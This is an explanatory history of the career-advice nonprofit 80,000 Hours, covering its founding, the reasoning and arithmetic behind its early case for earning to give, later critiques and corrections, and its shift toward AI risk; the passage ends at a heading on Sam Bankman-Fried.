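# How 80,000 Hours changed its advice on AI careers, 2011 to 2025

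## What 80,000 Hours is and how its advice is built

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that gives people free advice on how to do good with their careers. William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started it in Oxford in 2011, when both were students there and unsure what to do with their own careers. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others, and then try to act on what they find. The press first noticed the organisation because it claimed that a graduate might do more good by earning a high salary and donating much of it than by working for a charity. It now focuses mainly on artificial intelligence. Risks from AI have been at the top of its list of world problems since 2016, and 80,000 Hours says it shifted most of its effort to them in early 2025.

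### From a student talk to an organisation

The idea grew out of Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, launched it in 2009 with MacAskill and with Bernadette Young, a doctor and Ord's wife. Todd signed the pledge about a week after hearing Ord speak at his college. In an interview recorded in June 2022 for 80,000 Hours' podcast, he recalled being persuaded by Ord's comparison of what charities spend to give someone one more year of healthy life. Britain's health service pays about £20,000 for such a year. Some charities provide one for a tenth of that, some for a hundredth, and the very best perhaps for a thousandth.

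Todd and his friends reasoned that if charities differ a thousandfold in impact, so do careers, because a person could multiply their impact just by moving from a weak charity to a strong one. This reasoning is a little hasty because it assumes that one more employee adds about as much to the strong charity's work as to the weak one's. Several of the ideas explained below are meant to check such assumptions.

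At a Giving What We Can committee meeting, Todd mentioned that he wanted to give a talk on which careers do the most good. MacAskill had been planning the same talk, so they wrote it together and gave it in February 2011 to 20 or 25 people. In the first half, MacAskill argued for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. In the second half, Todd argued that research, government policy and advocacy could do even more good. By his count, about six people in the room completely changed their career plans. One of them, Richard Batty, told MacAskill that he should start an organisation.

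Over the summer Batty, MacAskill and two others from the audience, Matt Gibb and Robbie Shade, set up a group called High Impact Careers. Todd rejoined them late in the summer and took charge. He hated the name, and the group changed it in about October. In November MacAskill went on the *Today* programme, one of the biggest radio shows in Britain, and the team stayed up all night to build a website before the broadcast. Published founding dates differ because writers count different steps as the founding. The reference entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, gives July 2011, while other sources give February or October.

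The new name came from the opening line of a philosophy paper, where MacAskill told readers they had about 70,000 hours in their careers. Todd asked a friend, a professor of poetry, whether 70,000 or 80,000 sounded better. The professor chose 80,000 for the rhythm, and MacAskill changed his paper to match. Working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years comes to 80,000 hours.

Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours both wanted to hire staff, which required a registered charity. Their leaders created one to house the two projects and voted in December 2011 to name it the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its first five employees, including Todd, started work in July 2012. 80,000 Hours remained part of this charity, later renamed Effective Ventures, until 1 April 2025. 80,000 Hours now consists of a company that runs the programmes and a charity that handles donations.

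### What it offers

Most people encounter 80,000 Hours through its website, which has a career guide, career reviews and "problem profiles", articles that each assess one world problem and how to work on it. Todd self-published the guide as a book in 2016, according to *80,000 Hours*, Publishers Weekly's review of the new edition. Penguin Random House published that edition in May 2026. The organisation also offers one-on-one calls with an adviser, a podcast of long interviews and a job board. It ran a candidate search, which gives employers lists of promising people, from 2018 to January 2021 and restarted it in 2023. It began a video programme in 2025.

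About 50 people work at 80,000 Hours. By early 2026, more than 10 million people had read its website, and its advisers had spoken to more than 7,500 people. Its yearly costs rose from about $3.2 million in 2020 to $10.4 million in 2024, according to its review of 2023 to mid-2025. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The advice is aimed mainly at English speakers between 18 and 45 who have real choice over their work. The individual advising is aimed mainly at unusually ambitious and able people within that group.

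For years 80,000 Hours judged its success mostly by plan changes, in which a reader switches to a different career plan and the organisation attributes the switch to its own influence. More than 3,000 people have reported a significant plan change. The figure relies on self-reports, including people's own expectations that their new plans will do more good. Some of them would presumably have found similar work without help.

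### The ideas behind the advice

Thinking at the margin means judging a decision by what one more unit of money or effort would add, as the EA Forum's *Thinking at the margin* defines it. A kitchen's first fire extinguisher matters a great deal, but a fifth adds almost nothing, however useful fire extinguishers are on average. The same applies to workers, so a country may gain little from one more doctor even if it owes its health to the doctors it already has.

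Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens because of a choice and what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes paramedics aside and revives the victim, but damages the victim's spine through lack of training. The paramedics would have saved the victim without the injury, so the bystander's counterfactual impact is the damaged spine. Similarly, if a fundraiser brings in £1,000 that the donors would otherwise have given to another charity, he has done good only if his own charity uses the money better.

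Replaceability is this idea applied to jobs. If you turn a job down, someone else will do it, so your impact is only the difference between what you and that person would achieve. Jeff Kaufman, an early blogger on effective altruism, gave an example in *Replaceability* (2012). A surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70, saves about 4,000 lives. If she chooses to retire at 47, her colleagues cover for her until the hospital hires a replacement, and the 2,000 patients she would still have saved survive anyway.

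How far this applies outside the example depends on how hiring works in practice, and 80,000 Hours changed its mind about that. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) keeps the logic but notes that employers often leave a skilled post empty when they cannot find a suitable person.

80,000 Hours compares world problems by their scale, neglectedness and solvability, though some of its pages call scale "importance" and solvability "tractability". It first published this framework in April 2016. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, in its 2026 career guide, explains the factors with everyday examples.

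Scale is how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. In 2005 a BBC journalist urged the British to save energy by unplugging their phone chargers. The physicist David MacKay measured some chargers and worked out that if everyone did this for ever, the country would cut its energy use by at most 0.01%. Insulating a house saves over 900 times as much energy per person.

Neglectedness is how little work a problem already gets. People take the easiest opportunities first, so each additional worker achieves less. 80,000 Hours thinks progress most likely grows with the logarithm of the resources spent, which means a problem with ten times the funding offers about a tenth as much progress per extra pound. The rule can fail for very new fields. The guide says that where fewer than about a hundred people work on an issue, returns may rise for a while as the field grows.

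Solvability is how much extra effort on a problem would achieve, and some efforts do harm. Scared Straight was an American programme that took young offenders into prisons to frighten them out of crime. Its participants improved less than similar teenagers who stayed out of the programme, though it looked like a success because they committed fewer crimes than before. One state research institute estimated that it did over $200 of harm for each dollar spent.

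The three factors roughly multiply. If one problem is ten times bigger than another and otherwise equal, an extra person working on it has ten times the impact. A problem can therefore rank high despite scoring badly on one factor, provided it is enormous or almost nobody works on it, so even a risk as speculative as AI seemed in 2016 could rank high. The ranking doesn't account for differences between people, so readers still have to weigh how well they would do in the jobs open to them, which the organisation calls personal fit.

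They also have to think about how a job affects their later chances. Career capital covers the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that help a person have more impact in future, and 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* adds character to the list. A graduate who spends two years learning to manage projects at an ordinary company may do little good in that time but be far more useful to a charity afterwards. The founders came to the idea late. When Todd chose in 2012 between 80,000 Hours, a job in investment and a doctorate, he compared only the good he expected to do over the next five or ten years. He now thinks he was lucky, because the concept might have pushed him towards finance or the doctorate, since people tend to equate career capital with obvious credentials.

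Longtermism is the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. If a factory buries leaking drums of solvent, the harm to a child who drinks the water does not seem to matter less if she is born a century later. 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism* bases the case on three premises: the lives of future people matter, there could be a vast number of them, and people alive today can affect how those lives go. The third premise is the hardest to establish, since the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict within decades.

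Existential risks are the most plausible exception, because their effects would be permanent. The term covers human extinction and any other event that would destroy most of humanity's future potential for good. Even a war that killed hundreds of millions would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can learn and do a wide range of tasks, as humans can. A chess program can only play chess, but an AGI could learn varied tasks the way a new office worker can learn invoicing one week and handle complaints the next. On its current strategy page, 80,000 Hours instead describes systems able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks, such as scientific research or running a business. It counts the possible results among the existential risks, because such systems might seek to disempower humanity or help a small group seize power.

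### Ranking, jobs and message

Since 2011 the organisation has changed which problem it ranks first, which jobs it recommends and how it presents its message to the public, though not always at the same time. The first talk named four routes to impact, but after the radio appearance people thought 80,000 Hours was about earning to give, and by Todd's account that image lasted until 2015 or 2016. AI topped the problem ranking for almost nine years before the organisation made it the focus of its strategy.

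By September 2026, the website menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed loss of control over AI first among the problems. It listed nine AI-focused careers ahead of eight others, including earning to give. The public message had also spread beyond careers. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (November 2026), Rob Wiblin told people who cannot switch to working on AI full time that the general public could have more effect than the AI companies.

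### Timeline

- 2009: Ord, MacAskill and Young launch Giving What We Can.
- February 2011: MacAskill and Todd give their talk on high-impact careers in Oxford.
- Summer 2011: MacAskill and three members of the audience start High Impact Careers.
- October 2011: the group renames itself 80,000 Hours.
- November 2011: MacAskill presents earning to give on BBC radio, and the website goes up.
- December 2011: the founders vote for the name Centre for Effective Altruism.
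- July 2012: the first full-time staff start work.
- 2015: 80,000 Hours goes through Y Combinator, an American programme for start-ups, and begins to play down earning to give.
- April 2016: it publishes its framework for comparing world problems.
- 2016: risks from AI reach the top of its problem list.
- 2017: the podcast begins.
- 2018: the candidate search begins.
- 2022: Todd steps down as chief executive, and Howie Lempel succeeds him.
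- November 2022: the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses; its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the best-known example of earning to give.
- 2023: the second edition of the career guide appears, with Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale.
- January 2024: Niel Bowerman becomes chief executive.
- March 2025: 80,000 Hours announces its focus on AGI.
- 1 April 2025: it leaves Effective Ventures and becomes independent.
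- July 2025: it launches the YouTube channel AI in Context.
- May 2026: Penguin Random House publishes the new career guide.

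## The 2011 argument for earning to give

MacAskill supplied the argument that made 80,000 Hours known, though he did not invent all of it. Todd recalled in his 80,000 Hours interview that the blogger Brian Tomasik had probably written about earning to give and replaceability before Todd and MacAskill planned their first talk. MacAskill developed these ideas into a philosophy paper. His 38-page draft from 2011 was titled *Against the common-sense view of ethical careers*, and a journal published the final version online in June 2013 as *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*.

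MacAskill thought a typical graduate could make a much bigger difference by taking a well-paid job and giving the money away than by working for a charity. The common-sense view is that people who want to help others should work for a charity because such jobs make a difference, and he agreed that making a difference was what counted.

### The argument step by step

His example is Sophie, a graduate with two job offers. She can work for a charity as a doctor in the developing world and earn an average of $50,000 a year over her career. Or she can take a job that pays an average of $150,000, give away two thirds and live on the same $50,000.

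If she takes the well-paid job, her $100,000 a year covers two charity salaries. She can pay someone to do the work she would have done herself, and a second person as well.

Someone earning to give can also choose where the money goes. Few people can count on getting a job at the best charity in the world, but anyone can donate to it. MacAskill cited the Disease Control Priorities Project, a survey of what health programmes in poor countries cost and achieve. By its figures, the best programmes did 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one.

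She can also switch causes later. Over thirty years of work, new evidence or arguments may persuade her that another problem matters more. A donor can move her money from poverty to climate change quite easily, whereas a poverty specialist would struggle to start again in green technology.

Finally, if Sophie turns down the charity job, someone else will do it. If she would save ten lives a week and the next candidate would save nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week. Someone else would also have taken the well-paid job, but that person would probably have given away very little, so nearly all of Sophie's donations are extra.

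### The arithmetic

Most of these advantages multiply. Suppose Sophie's donations pay for N workers, at a charity Q times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and other people would have done a share R of her charity work without her. Then:

**good done by donating ÷ good done by charity work = (N × Q) ÷ (1 − R)**

MacAskill guessed that N was 2, Q was 10 and R was 0.5, which he called conservative. These values make donating 40 times better. The calculation excludes the freedom to switch causes later, which would raise the result. Replaceability only doubles the result, and most of the 40 comes from assuming that Sophie can find a charity ten times better than the one that would have hired her.

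In *How Many Lives Should I Save?*, the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu published one of Toby Ord's calculations of how many lives a donor could save. Someone who earned the British median income of £18,500 and gave away £9,500 a year for 40 years would save 1,350 lives, a few more than Oskar Schindler did. Ord assumed a cost of $450 per death averted, a midpoint estimate from the Disease Control Priorities Project. At that cost, Sophie's donations would save about 8,900 people over 40 years. By MacAskill's guesses, she would save about 220 if she spent those years at the charity instead.

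MacAskill used bigger numbers on launch day, 22 November 2011. In *Banking as an ethical career*, a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre for ethics, he wrote that a banker could earn well over £6 million and give away half, and that each member of 80,000 Hours could expect to save over 10,000 lives. He did not show how he calculated the second figure, but £3 million comes to about 10,700 lives at Ord's cost per life and exchange rate. If he got the figure this way, he was crediting every member with a banker's donations, including those going into research.

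The estimates soon fell. By May 2012 Todd and Sebastian Farquhar, a fellow student, estimated that a moderately successful donor could save over 2,000 lives by paying for a million malaria nets. The figure comes from *The Ethical Careers Debate* (2012), their exchange with the socialist Pete Mills. Ten years later Jeff Kaufman, the blogger with the surgeon example, put the cost of saving a life at about $5,000, a cautious reading of estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* quotes him telling a radio station in December 2022 that he and his wife had given GiveWell's recommended charities about $1 million, enough to save something like 200 people.

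At $5,000 per life, Sophie's donations save 800 people instead of 8,900. Whether her donations still do 40 times as much good as her charity work depends on the charity she would have joined. If that charity also needs eleven times as much money to save a life as people thought, she would have saved only 20 people there, and the ratio is unchanged. If the estimate of its cost was correct, she would have saved 220, and her donations do less than four times as much good. The 2011 estimate of lives saved was far too high in both cases, but higher costs alone do not make the charity job the better choice.

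### Why the money went to global health

MacAskill thought the argument worked for almost any cause that money can advance, including reducing animal suffering, limiting climate change and even opposing capitalism. But the calculation requires an estimate of what it costs to do a given amount of good, and in 2011 health in poor countries was the field where researchers had published such estimates. Giving What We Can had already put a lot of work into comparing them. A health charity could also spend a donation on malaria nets without first finding rare specialists.

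The evidence was good enough to answer people who thought aid was useless, as one of Giving What We Can's researchers did in the comments under Savulescu's post. Eradicating smallpox had cost $1.4 billion and saved 122 million lives. Even if the rest of the roughly $4 trillion ever spent on aid had achieved nothing, aid would still have saved one life for about every $30,000 spent. The founders were already interested in existential risk, but they had no comparable figures for it.

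### The talk and the press campaign

Earning to give was only one of the four routes in the Oxford talk of February 2011. In his half, MacAskill said he had decided to give away everything he earned above about £20,000 a year after tax. Todd's half covered research, government policy and advocacy, but by his account no one remembered it. Advocacy can multiply a person's impact, since someone who persuades two others to earn to give may do more good than by earning to give alone. MacAskill's draft paper ended on a similar point.

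MacAskill later gave the talk at many other universities, while the publicity focused increasingly on the part people found memorable. Todd remembers that the group had a poster at the Oxford freshers' fair that autumn with a picture of a doctor and a banker and the question of which had more impact. Some students came over to complain, and others signed up.

To get national press coverage, the group copied Giving What We Can, which had attracted a lot of it with its story of Oxford academics giving away their money. Niel Bowerman, the future chief executive, apparently arranged to run into a university press officer at the pub and pitched him MacAskill's paper. This led to a campaign called "Banker vs. Aid Worker". "Become a banker. An ethical banker," 80,000 Hours told readers on launch day, adding that a banker's donations might help ten times as many people as an aid worker could. MacAskill's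 blog post mentioned careers with influence and careers in research only in one sentence near the end.

The argument made a good news story in November 2011. The financial crisis was recent, and the High Pay Commission published a report attacking executive salaries on the same day. Todd now thinks 80,000 Hours could have given the same talks without the media coverage, which brought in few people who were serious about changing careers and gave everyone else a lasting impression of the organisation. Some people missed the point about donating and thought it was recommending banking for its own sake. At an effective altruism conference in August 2014, many attendees still saw the organisation mainly as an advocate of earning to give, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*. MacAskill also came to regret the marketing, and in 2015 the organisation used a poll of its staff to correct the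 impression.

### Should everyone be a banker?

On the *Today* programme, the presenter John Humphrys objected that by this logic everyone should become a banker and no one should work for a charity. According to *Today Show*, 80,000 Hours' own account of the interview, MacAskill replied that charity jobs are very competitive and that his group was not persuasive enough to cause a shortage. This marginal reasoning is a fair answer. In the paper, MacAskill went further and wrote that the argument works only because the richest tenth of the world's people hold 85% of its wealth and mostly keep it, and that the advice would stop being true if they gave enough of it away.

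The answer is weaker for small organisations. Losing a few dozen graduates would make little difference to the charity sector, but 80,000 Hours was talking to the people most likely to join a handful of new and unusual charities, including its own parent charity. A few dozen people were a large part of those charities' potential recruits.

Humphrys also asked whether young bankers would stay generous as they got older. MacAskill hoped that members would keep one another to their promises, and that students, who are used to living on little, would find it easier to go on doing so. In the paper he suggested that donors announce their plans publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or even sign a legally binding deed. They could also try a lucrative job for a year or two to gauge the risk. These precautions were sensible, but nobody could know in 2011 how well they would work, because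 most members had hardly started their careers.

The other guest, Ian Hislop, edited the satirical magazine *Private Eye* and had made a television programme about Victorian bankers who gave to good causes. He wondered why 80,000 Hours didn't try to persuade people who were already rich. MacAskill agreed that someone should. He added that ethical recruits might make better bankers than the greedy people he partly blamed for the financial crisis.

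### Harmful jobs

The choice of banking raised a moral problem, which Anthony Drinkwater pointed out in the first comment under MacAskill's Uehiro Centre post. He proposed becoming a hit man, arguing that he would earn ten times as much as a banker and give half of it away, and that someone else would do the work if he refused. He asked whether he could join 80,000 Hours.

MacAskill answered with the doctrine of double effect, which permits someone to cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a much greater good, but not as a means to it. A hit man kills to get paid, whereas a banker who harms people doesn't aim to, and would avoid it if he could earn as much some other way. Drinkwater pointed out that a drunk driver doesn't aim to harm anyone either. MacAskill replied that the drunk driver is not pursuing any greater good.

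In the paper, MacAskill discussed harm at length and made two claims. The Weak Claim is that donating from a well-paid but morally innocuous job, such as engineering, pharmacy or flying planes, is typically better than charity work. The Strong Claim is that donating from a morally controversial job is often better still if the job pays more. He ruled out working as a hit man, drug dealer or concentration camp guard. His examples of controversial jobs included working for petrochemical companies or arms manufacturers and speculating on the price of wheat.

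Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she had refused the job, someone else would have taken it, and carbon dioxide emissions would probably have been at least as high. So nobody is worse off because she took it, and the people she donates to are better off. MacAskill compared her to Jim, the philosopher Bernard Williams's character who can save 19 people by shooting one man who would die anyway. Even Williams, who used the case to criticise utilitarianism, supposed that Jim should probably shoot.

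A wheat trader is a harder case. She makes different trades from the ones her replacement would have made, so she harms different people, some of whom would otherwise have been unharmed. MacAskill thought the job could still be right if she did less harm than her replacement, or if her donations did far more good than her trading did harm. He compared the second case to bombing a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. On his view, saving 101 people would not justify causing 100 such deaths.

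His real-life example was Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis so that he could pay to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have. An ordinary trader is much less able to underperform on purpose, because the bonus she plans to donate depends on doing the job well.

The harm may also be far larger than a donor can repair. A later post on the Uehiro Centre's blog quotes a writer named Allen, who said he had spent more than three decades on Wall Street. He thought that the people who packaged mortgages into securities could not undo the damage even by giving away everything they had ever earned. If he is right, a donor in that business can defend her job only by arguing that others would have done nearly all the same harm without her. That claim is plausible for a junior employee but much less so for someone who invents a new product.

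MacAskill also considered integrity. In another of Williams's cases, George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job making them, and someone keener will take it if he refuses. MacAskill was willing to grant that George has a strong reason to refuse. But he thought many graduates had no such deep commitment against working in finance or oil, and that others were mistaken about what their commitments required. He gave the example of Friedrich Engels, who supported Karl Marx's research by working for a capitalist firm he hated.

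### The debate with Pete Mills

Both sides in the *Oxford Left Review* debate cited Engels in support of their case. Mills, who had studied politics and sociology at Oxford and the London School of Economics, accused 80,000 Hours of pretending to be neutral, because it said it was open to any way of doing good but in practice had one dominant answer. He argued that once a donor's impact can be given a number, such as 2,000 lives saved, and a campaigner's cannot, every other career becomes an afterthought. Todd and Farquhar replied that only half of their members were considering professional philanthropy. This answered his criticism as it applied to the members, but he had described the public message quite accurately.

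Mills's main objection was political. He argued that a banker's donations depend on the bank's profits, which gives the banker a stake in the system that keeps people poor, and that a banker could hardly criticise the bank in public and keep the job. Todd and Farquhar answered that some high earners, such as doctors, do nothing to prop up capitalism, and that a trader's job will exist whether or not a particular graduate takes it. Mills took this to mean that there would always be bankers and that nothing could change. Todd and Farquhar had meant only that turning down a job at a bank does not shrink the banking industry. They were right about that, though a campaign against banks might shrink it.

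Mills had a stronger argument when he said that politics is not labour and that no one will replace you if you fail to do it. A protest movement does not have a fixed number of posts and a queue of applicants. Todd and Farquhar answered that a donor could pay several campaigners to do the same work, but added that if there weren't enough equally skilled campaigners to fund, it would be better to become one. This is a large concession, because it applies wherever good people are harder to find than money. In the formula, Sophie's $100,000 might then pay for less than one worker as good as she is.

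Mills never agreed with Todd and Farquhar about the role of numbers in choosing a career. He asked what the expected value of the civil rights movement had been, and said that calculations exclude this kind of change by design. Todd and Farquhar asked how anyone could justify choosing a career to make a difference if they could not even estimate its benefits. Mills had found a real bias, since people tend to focus on benefits that are easy to count and neglect the rest. But he offered no way to tell a promising campaign from a hopeless one, and a graduate choosing a career needs at least a rough method.

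A commenter on the LessWrong post *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist* later made a better case for Mills than Mills had. The commenter argued that telling one friend not to bother voting may be good advice, because a single vote almost never matters, but that a media campaign giving everyone this advice would be irresponsible. Similarly, losing one activist to banking changes little, but a message that draws away many of them could ruin a movement's chances. Others replied that 80,000 Hours would change its advice if enough people followed it. That works only if the organisation notices in time and people hear the new advice as clearly as the old.

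As for Engels, Mills said that his compromise had been temporary and that his double life had driven him to illness, depression and breakdown.

### The correction

Much of this reasoning relied on replaceability, and people applied the idea to their own careers. Prospect's *Being Superman* describes a banker named Alexander who might have gone to build dams. His brother reasoned that some other engineer would have built them anyway, so Alexander decided to give away part of his salary instead.

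Todd criticised this reasoning as too simple in his 2012 thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* What he called the Simple Analysis compares a worker only with the person who would otherwise have had the job. But if Sophie takes a charity post, the candidate she beat goes to work somewhere else and displaces another person there, and so on. Her impact depends on what happens at every step.

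He did not correct the public version until July 2015, when he published an apology on the 80,000 Hours website. He wrote that in its early days the organisation had sometimes suggested that the direct impact of a job is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful work. But the argument shows only that a person's impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If half of the apparent impact is real, a job that seems to do a lot of good or harm still does a lot. Some posts would stay empty if that person didn't take them, and the best candidate may be much better than the next.

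Todd also denied that replaceability excuses harm. He said that if a hit man is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. He did not discuss how this fits with MacAskill's use of the example of Jim, who shoots a man who would have died anyway to save 19 others.

The correction matters much less for Sophie than for someone with an offer from one of the best charities. If nobody would have replaced Sophie at the charity, R is zero and donating still does 20 times as much good as working there, provided that she can find a charity ten times as good. For the person with the better offer, Q is 1, so donating does at most twice as much good as working, and less if the charity can't find anyone nearly as good to hire with the money.

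Todd worried that the argument had put people off these jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. *Our mistakes* also admits that 80,000 Hours may have encouraged some people to turn down jobs they should have accepted, but it doesn't estimate how many.

Todd still defended earning to give, but he now called replaceability a relatively weak argument for it. He preferred to argue that some people are unusually good at making money, that donations can go wherever they are most needed at the time, that good research exists on how to spend them, and that well-paid careers often build career capital. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a later post on the EA Forum, argues that the chain of replacements may also count in favour of donating. A person who takes a job that an equally suitable candidate would have filled may mostly free that candidate to pursue different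 priorities, whereas a donor can make sure the money serves her own priorities.

Todd suggested that anyone choosing between real offers look at career capital, personal fit and whether the organisation does important work. Readers who wanted to know how replaceable they were could ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

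## Why earning to give lost first place, 2014 to 2023

At Effective Altruism Global in San Francisco in August 2014, many attendees still saw 80,000 Hours mainly as an advocate of earning to give. The staff were used to this view from journalists, but the attendees were supposed to know them best. 80,000 Hours later listed this reputation as a mistake, because it had put off people who would otherwise have been interested.

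The staff did not want to abandon earning to give. 80,000 Hours first published its main article on why and how to do it in September 2014, a month after the conference. But the staff now thought it suited fewer people than they had first believed, and much of their audience hadn't noticed this change.

### The poll of July 2015

MacAskill tried to settle the matter in July 2015 with a post for 80,000 Hours. He had asked the team what portion of "altruistically motivated graduates from a good university" who were open to any career path should aim to earn to give in the long term, "at this point in time, and on the margin". MacAskill and Roman Duda answered 15%, Todd 20% and Rob Wiblin 10%.

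MacAskill called this a straw poll, not a definitive answer, which was sensible because four colleagues who work together will tend to agree. The poll was also about a narrow group, which excluded people set on becoming doctors, people who need a high income to support a family, and people who don't want to leave a well-paid career. It covered only long-term plans, and MacAskill still thought that well-paid jobs were often excellent for a few years because they build career capital. 80,000 Hours often told undecided graduates to try consulting.

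He thought that in the long term most of these graduates should go into politics, policy or valuable research, start companies or charities, or work for organisations that do a lot of good.

### Why the number had fallen

Most of MacAskill's reasons had to do with money becoming easier to find than people. Effective altruist organisations generally reported that a lack of suitable people held them back more than a lack of money. Some of the people earning to give already made enough that each could pay several salaries. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years. MacAskill thought that other foundations of that size might follow, and that they would all need talented people to spend the money well.

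Important but obscure ideas also seemed to find funding. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, had grown within a few years to transferring $7 million a year. Research into the responsible development of AI had been extremely niche a couple of years earlier, but Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy were now putting millions of dollars into it.

GiveDirectly is a poor example of a charity with enough money, because a charity that hands out cash can use almost any amount. Its growth shows that donors liked it, but is little evidence of whether it had enough. The AI example is much better, because a field with very few trained researchers can't quickly turn millions of dollars into good research.

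MacAskill also had a reason that would have been just as true in 2011. Many people want to do good only in ways they enjoy or that fit their other plans, and a lucrative career with large donations is ideal for some of them. They will supply part of the money anyway, he argued, so graduates who are willing to do anything should do the work that fewer people will take on.

He also offered what he called a boring mathematical reason, that there are many more ways to do good without earning to give than with it. This doesn't show much, because one option among many can still be what most people do, as farming was for most of recorded history.

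### A change of mind and a misunderstanding

The post both reported a real change of view and corrected a false impression. MacAskill admitted that in the early days the team had seen earning to give as the right long-term plan for a large share of people, if not more, so the public had not simply misunderstood. The arrival of large donors gave the team a reason to lower its estimate.

The rest was a communication problem, which MacAskill attributed partly to the use of earning to give as a "marketing strategy" at the launch. The advice about consulting made the problem worse, because graduates who hear that consulting is a good first job can easily take this as advice to earn to give.

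After the words "marketing strategy" started an argument on Facebook, MacAskill added a clarification on 12 July. He had meant that 80,000 Hours often illustrated its advice by comparing earning to give with charity work, and that it didn't push back when journalists wanted to focus on this. He said it had never pretended that earning to give was its only interest. He regretted how he had presented the idea, because he hadn't appreciated how sticky it would be or that he would have to steer journalists away from it. His account is slightly generous to 80,000 Hours, since the campaign opened by telling readers to become bankers, but nothing suggests that he set out to mislead anyone.

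He also thought that people within effective altruism who would be happy doing other things perhaps rated earning to give too highly, but that far too few altruistic people outside the movement considered it at all.

### Hurford's reply

Peter Hurford, who had recently been trying to raise money for several effective altruist projects, replied on the EA Forum. He thought about 50% of the movement should earn to give, and perhaps as many as 80%.

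He started from the amount of donated money that each charity worker can put to use. If each worker needs *s* dollars a year and each donor gives *d*, then:

**share of people who should earn to give = s ÷ (s + d)**

This formula describes Hurford's reasoning, though he didn't write it out. The first three rows below use his figures, and the last two each change one assumption.

| Case | Needed per worker | Given per donor | Share earning to give |
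|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | $2.5 million | $9,500 | 99.6% |
| GiveDirectly, lowest estimate | $40,000 | $56,000 | 42% |
| A charity that mainly pays salaries | $50,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| The same, with the average donation for 2014 | $50,000 | $16,500 | 75% |
| The same as the 50% case, with a foundation paying four-fifths | $10,000 | $50,000 | 17% |

The Against Malaria Foundation had two full-time employees and could use about $5 million more in 2015. Hurford did not take the 99.6% literally, because the next person to join a charity is unlikely to create as much use for money as those two did. For GiveDirectly, he combined a low estimate of its needs with the amount that people earning to give expected to donate within three years. This gave one donor for every 1.4 workers, which he mistakenly reported as a 29% share for donors instead of 42%.

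Hurford thought many workers would join charities that grow by hiring, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety. Those charities mainly need donors to cover salaries. If only 15% of people earned to give, each would have to donate around $300,000 a year to pay for the rest. The actual average in 2014 was $16,500. Hurford assumed a hopeful but realistic $50,000 a year each and estimated that 50% of people would need to earn to give.

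The last two rows show that the share depends heavily on the large foundations. If donors keep giving what they gave in 2014, the formula produces a share close to Hurford's upper figure. If a foundation such as Good Ventures provides most of the money, the share is close to the staff poll. Hurford doubted that the large foundations' money had really arrived. Three people had told him they were surprised that nobody had already funded his projects, and many of the projects still needed money.

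Hurford also argued that well-paid jobs teach useful skills, and that moving from one into charity work is easier than going the other way. Earning to give also suits more people, he said, since many can keep the job and home they have. He granted that he was partly answering a different question. MacAskill had asked what the next talented, highly motivated graduate should do if willing to do anything, while Hurford was describing a good balance for the whole movement.

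One commenter, who was funding projects, settled on 25% to 50%. He pointed out that people who go into government, academia or journalism do not need effective altruists to pay their salaries, so Hurford's calculation should leave them out. He also suspected that Hurford and 80,000 Hours were defining earning to give differently. Hurford's survey figure included anyone who earned $60,000 and gave away a tenth. 80,000 Hours probably meant people who earned over $100,000 and gave away half, and fewer donors like that would be enough.

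The case for earning to give also depends on which problem people prioritise. A malaria charity can spend millions of dollars on nets with almost no staff, but AI safety in 2015 needed researchers, and there were few. MacAskill wrote that people who put global poverty first, and think cash transfers are among the best ways to reduce it, should probably want more than 10% to earn to give. Hurford said much the same about people who favour the health charities GiveWell recommends. Putting AI at the top of its list in 2016 therefore gave 80,000 Hours another reason to recommend careers other than earning to give.

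### The worry about going too far

By 2016 MacAskill was worried about the opposite mistake, that too few people would earn to give. He still thought about 15% was right, but only 10% of attendees at that year's Effective Altruism Global planned to earn to give in the long term. 80,000 Hours also informally surveyed organisations at the conference and found that, on average, they were only slightly more short of people than of money. This finding weakens the first of his reasons from the year before.

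He cared most about which people made up the 15% who earn to give. Suppose that each year Jane can either donate $100,000 or write eight research papers, while Joe can either donate $50,000 or write three papers of the same quality. Jane could donate more, but every $100,000 from her means eight fewer papers, while the same amount from Joe means only six fewer, so Joe should earn the money and Jane should do the research. Similarly, a successful trader should think harder before leaving their job than a software engineer whose skills a charity could use directly.

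MacAskill also gave reasons not to leave all the funding to big foundations. Their priorities might change, they overlook small projects, and some limit their share of a charity's budget. If a foundation will pay at most half, each dollar from another donor lets it give one more.

These qualifications spread less widely than the headline. In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours wrote that the post on earning to give had "created a much stronger meme than we intended". By then, some readers had concluded that 80,000 Hours only cared about AI, but it decided not to publish a similar post to correct them because it feared another overreaction.

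### Sam Bankman-Fried

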